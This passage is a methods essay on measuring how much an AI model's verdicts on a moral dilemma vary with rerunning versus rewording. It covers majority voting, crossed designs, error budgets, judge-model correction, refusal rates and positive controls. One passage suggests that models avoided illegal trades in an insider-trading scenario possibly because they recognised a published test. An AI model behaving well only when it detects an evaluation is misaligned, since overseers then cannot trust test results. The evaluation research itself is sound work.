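Two runs of the same dilemma that differ only in their random seed can also end up working from different facts. Hydari and Iqbal describe how, in an agent that uses tools, a different token can become a different search query, which returns different information. If the two runs then reach different verdicts, the disagreement still counts toward the noise floor, because only rerunning produced it. Replaying recorded search results would show how much of the disagreement came from the facts and how much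 from the reasoning.

### What a majority vote removes

A common remedy for noise is to run the model several times and take the majority verdict. This works well if the model usually gives the same answer. The table shows how often repeating the whole procedure would change the majority verdict when there are two possible verdicts.

| Rate of the favoured verdict | One answer | Majority of 3 | Majority of 15 | Majority of 101 |
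|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | 48% | 46% | 34% | 4% |
| 52% | 50% | 50% | 49% | 45% |

In the second row, 101 votes make the reported verdict almost perfectly repeatable, but 40% of the model's individual answers still give the opposite verdict. A reader who sees only "permissible" can't tell this case from one in which every run agreed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's reference verdicts have a mild form of the same problem, since a two-to-one majority counts the same as a unanimous one. Publishing the vote count with the verdict would fix this.

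Majority voting can also make a test look more sensitive to wording. For example, a model might answer "permissible" 55% of the time under one wording and 45% under another. Single answers to the two wordings would then differ 50.5% of the time, about as often as reruns of the same wording. If each verdict is instead the majority of 101 answers, the two wordings differ 74% of the time and reruns of the same wording 26%, so a ten-point shift in the rate of "permissible" answers looks like a reversal.

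For a long deliberation, each vote needs a complete run from the beginning, because fifteen continuations of the same opening would all share the random choices made in that opening. In the Earl Grey example, the model would blame the man in 90% of continuations that share the autonomy opening, although it blames him in only 62% of full runs.

Models that see one another's answers during a debate aren't independent voters either. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen had three models answer in turn, the models reached consensus on virtually every dilemma, whereas pairs answering simultaneously initially agreed on only 53% to 66%. The speaking order affected which verdict the models agreed on. With GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, over 70% of dilemmas ended with only the other party blamed, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

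## Designing an experiment that separates noise from sensitivity

A researcher can use a crossed design to test whether rewording the Earl Grey dilemma changes a model's verdict on the man. The researcher writes $K$ wordings, runs each one $n$ times, and checks whether the verdict rate differs between wordings by more than the variation between reruns would explain.

### Choosing the wordings and the statistic

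The researcher has to define the population from which the ten paraphrases are sampled, such as first-person accounts of the quarrel that are all about the same length and end by asking who was at fault. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of exam-style questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

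The choice of which prompt variants to include can determine the result. Messing requires all variants of a prompt to keep the same task, content, answer format and amount of reasoning. In a test on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, one of five variants lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies to it were cut off. Messing excluded that variant, and the prompt then accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Keeping it and marking the cut-off replies wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%.

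Each wording also has to keep the facts of the case the same. Romanou and colleagues counted a change to a factual question as harmless if the correct answer stayed the same and the question still contained everything needed to find it. A moral dilemma has no answer key, so researchers need a list of its facts instead. In this case, the facts are that he had often seen caffeine bring on her anxiety, she asked for the tea, he nudged her to reconsider, she felt judged, and he doubts himself. Two people can check each wording against the list before anyone sees a verdict, because seeing the verdicts first might tempt them to reject wordings that gave surprising results.

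The researcher should also choose the statistic in advance, because some statistics miss effects that others detect. Suppose a rewording lowers a verdict's probability from 95% to 85%. The most common verdict stays the same, so a flip rate based on it misses the change. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which measures that used the full answer probabilities detected moderate effects that flip rates almost always missed. Many providers hide those probabilities, but verdict rates estimated from reruns also reflect such shifts.

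One suitable statistic is the chance that two runs disagree. Let $w$ be the within-wording variance and $b$ the between-wording variance. Two runs of the same wording disagree with probability $2w$, and two runs of independently chosen wordings disagree with probability $2w+2b$. The matched floor is therefore $2w$, and the excess due to wording is $2b$.

In the earlier example, the model's verdict rate is 20% under half of all wordings and 80% under the other half, so $w=0.16$ and $b=0.09$. Two runs disagree 32% of the time within a wording and 50% of the time across wordings, which is 18 percentage points more.

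The noise floor has to be measured across all the wordings, not just one as in Nguyen and Ahmad's experiment. If a model blames the man 99% of the time under one wording and 50% under another, the first gives a floor of 2% and the second a floor of 50%.

The researcher can test the excess with a permutation test, which *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes for two prompts. With ten wordings, the researcher pools all the verdicts, then shuffles the labels that show which wording each came from and recomputes the excess, several thousand times. If wording makes no difference, the labels are arbitrary, and the real excess should be about as large as the shuffled ones. If only 1% of the shuffles give an excess as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

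### Spending 1,000 calls

Suppose the researcher can afford 1,000 calls to the model and wants the average verdict rate over all wordings. The standard error of that average is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{b}{K} + \frac{w}{Kn}}$$

Reruns reduce only the second term. The table uses $b=0.09$ and $w=0.16$ and compares the result with the usual formula for 1,000 independent replies, which ignores variation between wordings.

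| Wordings | Reruns of each | Standard error | Standard error from the usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.096 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.044 | 0.016 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.016 |

With a single wording, the researcher would report a margin of 2.5 points either way on an estimate that is 30 points off.

If calls were the only cost, the best plan for estimating the average would be to use as many wordings as possible. But people have to write and check them. If a wording costs as much as $c$ calls, the error for a given budget is smallest at

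$$n = \sqrt{c\,\frac{w}{b}}$$

In the example, a wording that costs as much as 100 calls should get about 13 reruns.

Fewer wordings with more reruns of each are better for finding out whether wording matters at all. Suppose verdict rates are near 50% and vary across wordings in a bell curve with a standard deviation of five percentage points. With 1,000 calls in total, a standard test would detect this variation about half the time with five or ten wordings, but only about a quarter of the time with 50, because 20 reruns per wording give too rough an estimate of each rate.

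Libert and colleagues planned for the same five-point spread, with 100 runs of each of five paraphrases. They report a power above 80%, meaning that they would detect a spread of that size more than four times in five. That figure is roughly right if the test pools all five levels of seriousness in a scenario, but for a single level with a rate near 50%, the power is only about 31%.

A test that finds no significant excess over sampling noise doesn't establish robustness. The researcher should decide beforehand how much the verdict may move between wordings, such as a standard deviation of ten points, and call it robust only if the upper confidence limit for the movement is below that threshold.

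The error formula assumes that the wordings are independent draws from the population and that the runs are independent. Fifty paraphrases from one language model may not be independent draws. Romanou and colleagues note that paraphrasing with a model may standardise the language and reduce its diversity. If the 50 wordings were ten near-copies of each of five distinct wordings, and rates differed only between those five, the standard error would be 0.13 instead of 0.044. Having several people and several models write the wordings would help.

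### Sampled and fixed choices

The budget formula is a simple case of generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests with several sources of error. A pupil's essay mark, for instance, depends on the topic and the marker as well as on the pupil. Researchers first estimate how much variance each source contributes, then predict the error of designs they haven't yet run. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits chatbots' brand recommendations, uses the theory to work out whether an audit needs more reruns, more models or both.

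Generalizability theory treats some sources of variation as random and others as fixed. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats essay tasks and raters as random because those in the study stand in for a larger universe of them. Wordings of the Earl Grey dilemma are random in the same sense.

Messing treats temperature as a fixed factor, like the dose of a drug, because researchers choose it deliberately and don't want to generalise to temperatures in general. The choice of model is fixed for the same reason. A researcher interested in $T=0.2$ and $T=1$ should run the whole crossed design at both and report two results.

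Messing's measurements show how much design can matter. In the safety ratings mentioned earlier, three judge models rated 141 replies. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, disagreements between judges about particular replies for 16.7%, differences in how judges reacted to the wording of their instructions for 12.4%, and repeated runs for less than 0.5%. Moving from one prompt and one judge to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much and cut it by only another 5%.

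In a second test, models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. Messing computed 95% confidence intervals from a single judge and prompt and checked how often they contained the average over all the judges and prompts. This coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons but fell to 78% with 2,000.

Published rankings can also rest on uncertainty intervals that are too narrow. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on computer tasks, bases its intervals on reruns of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals don't overlap for 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

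Wording had little effect on Messing's safety ratings, but it moved some verdict rates by more than 90 points in Libert and colleagues' scenarios. A researcher can't reuse $b$ and $w$ from another task, so Messing recommends a small pilot. Ten wordings with ten runs each would give rough values for both.

### Drift, judges and refusals

If the researcher collected all the replies to one wording on Monday and all those to another on Friday, a change on the provider's servers would look like an effect of wording. Himmelreich's 16-point drop over nine days was large enough to cause this mistake. To prevent it, the researcher interleaves the wordings by dividing the experiment into rounds and running every wording once per round, in random order. Drift then affects all wordings about equally. The permutation test should shuffle labels only within rounds.

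The researcher also needs to record the date and time of each reply, the exact model version, the host, the settings and any code that identifies the server configuration. Nguyen and Ahmad reported when they collected their data because providers can update models without notice. With this log, the researcher can check whether anything changed between early and late rounds.

When a model answers in free prose, another model often has to read the verdict, and its mistakes can distort the comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relation. Let $\theta$ be the true share of replies that blame the man. Let $q_1$ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of blaming replies that it marks as blaming, and $q_0$ its specificity, the share of other replies that it marks correctly. The judge will then report a rate of

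$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, true rates of 20% and 80% appear as 34% and 76%. The gap between the two wordings shrinks from 60 points to 42 and the between-wording variance falls by about half, so a poor judge can make a model that is sensitive to wording look robust.

The opposite error can occur if the judge reads replies to some wordings more accurately than others. Suppose the model blames the man half the time under two wordings, but the judge's specificity is 80% for replies to one and 95% for replies to the other. The reported rates would be 55% and 47.5%, although the wording had no effect on the verdict.

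Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

To estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$, people have to label a sample of the replies the judge labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds that the confidence interval must also reflect the error in those two estimates.

Fiedler warns against estimating the judge's accuracy on one model's replies and applying that estimate to another's. The correction divides by a measure of the judge's quality, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When Mistral Large marked biology answers, it scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In one of the two subjects Fiedler examined closely, using the same correction across models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. In the Earl Grey experiment, people should label replies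 to every wording without knowing which wording each reply came from.

A two-way verdict makes the labels more reliable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's annotators agreed on 88.7% of free-form replies when judging whether the narrator was to blame, but on only about two thirds when choosing among five categories. Libert and colleagues avoided using a judge by having the agent act through a software command that a text search could find. This costs less and gives clearer labels, but the result holds only for that answer format.

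Refusals need their own category. Suppose one wording produces 60 verdicts against the man and 40 for him, and another produces 6 against, 4 for and 90 refusals. Among replies that give a verdict, 60% go against him in both cases, so an analysis that drops refusals would find no effect of wording. But a person asking for advice would always get a verdict with the first wording and only 10% of the time with the second. The researcher should report the refusal rate for each wording and test it in the same way as the verdict rate.

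Rewording a question until the model stops refusing is also risky. Nguyen and Ahmad at first changed a survey question about the importance of God because one model refused to answer the original. The reworded version was the least reliable of their ten questions. When they restored the original, it was only the sixth least reliable, and a question about abortion became the least reliable.

### A premise that should change the verdict

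A model that blames the man regardless of the story's details would pass every test so far, because it would blame him in every rerun of all ten wordings. The experiment therefore needs a positive control, an added fact that should change the verdict. This could be the premise suggested earlier, that the girlfriend had asked the man to stop her from drinking caffeine. The researcher adds it to each of the ten wordings and predicts in advance that the rate of blame will fall by at least a specified amount.

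Good controls are hard to find. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists features of a situation that shift people's judgments of what is permissible, including how the outcome is framed, how emotionally vivid the case is, and how close the people involved are. Some of those shifts may be biases, so a model that ignored these features could be judging better than people do. A request for help is a safer control because it bears on fault under almost any moral view.

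Libert and colleagues built controls of this kind into their scenarios. One version of the chemical-plant task adds a manager's permission to intervene, and another removes the need to act at once. Llama 3.3 scored 1.00 on this task overall, which means it chose consistently across paraphrases and chose correctly when the facts were decisive. In one scenario, GPT-5.4 also chose correctly when the facts were decisive, even though its choices in the ambiguous version were unstable. Stability and sensitivity to the facts are separate properties, so the experiment has to measure both.

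Three models made no illegal trades in 27,000 runs of reworded versions of the insider-trading scenario, but this may only be because they recognised a published test. A control would also help here. An experimenter could add that the company had already announced the news, which would make the trade legal. A model that still refused would probably be reacting to the scenario's surface features.

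Adding a premise to a prompt also changes its wording, so the premise has to change answers more than rewording the prompt or rerunning it unchanged does. Yang and colleagues found that swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, so the result of the swap isn't evidence that the model is particularly sensitive to gender.

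One reanalysis used a study of medical advice in which two Llama models answered three questions about each patient. Effects were larger than sampling noise in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 they were not significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase. With only 100 patient descriptions, some real effects could have gone undetected.

The paraphrases in that comparison changed about as many tokens as the edits did. This matters because, on two of the three questions, the flip rate rose from 5–6% to 13–14% as the share of tokens the paraphrases changed rose from 5% to 60%. For the Earl Grey control, the researcher could add an irrelevant sentence of the same length to a second copy of each wording.

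To check that their method could detect an obvious effect, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped 87% of the time in the smaller Llama model and 96% in the larger one. As a negative control, they made the patient one year older and asked the same question. Four of their five measures showed no significant effect in the smaller model, and the fifth was borderline.

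### When one run is enough

Libert and colleagues' design is hard to scale because it took 10,500 runs per model for only three scenarios. Someone with 3,000 dilemmas can't run each one 1,000 times, and for many purposes doesn't need to.

One run per case is enough for estimating an average over many cases, because adding a new dilemma reduces the error more than running an old one again. On MMLU, Messing found that using the budget for three runs of each question produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using it for more questions and, once those ran out, more prompts. Haase and colleagues think one run may also be enough to roughly rank steady models such as Gemini 3 Pro, but warn that a single sample could badly misplace a more variable model such as Grok 4.1.

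A single run isn't enough to draw conclusions about a particular dilemma or to attribute a changed verdict to an edit. Running 1,000 wordings once each would give an excellent estimate of the average verdict rate but wouldn't measure the noise floor.

The smallest design that separates noise from the effect of wording runs each wording twice, so ten wordings take 20 calls. The share of wordings whose two runs disagree estimates the floor. With $b=0.09$ and $w=0.16$, the standard error of the average verdict rate is 0.13, less than half the error from 1,000 reruns of one wording. Twenty calls are too few to detect a modest effect on a single dilemma, but a researcher could apply this design to hundreds of dilemmas, average the floor and the excess over all of them, and use the larger design only for the dilemmas that matter most.
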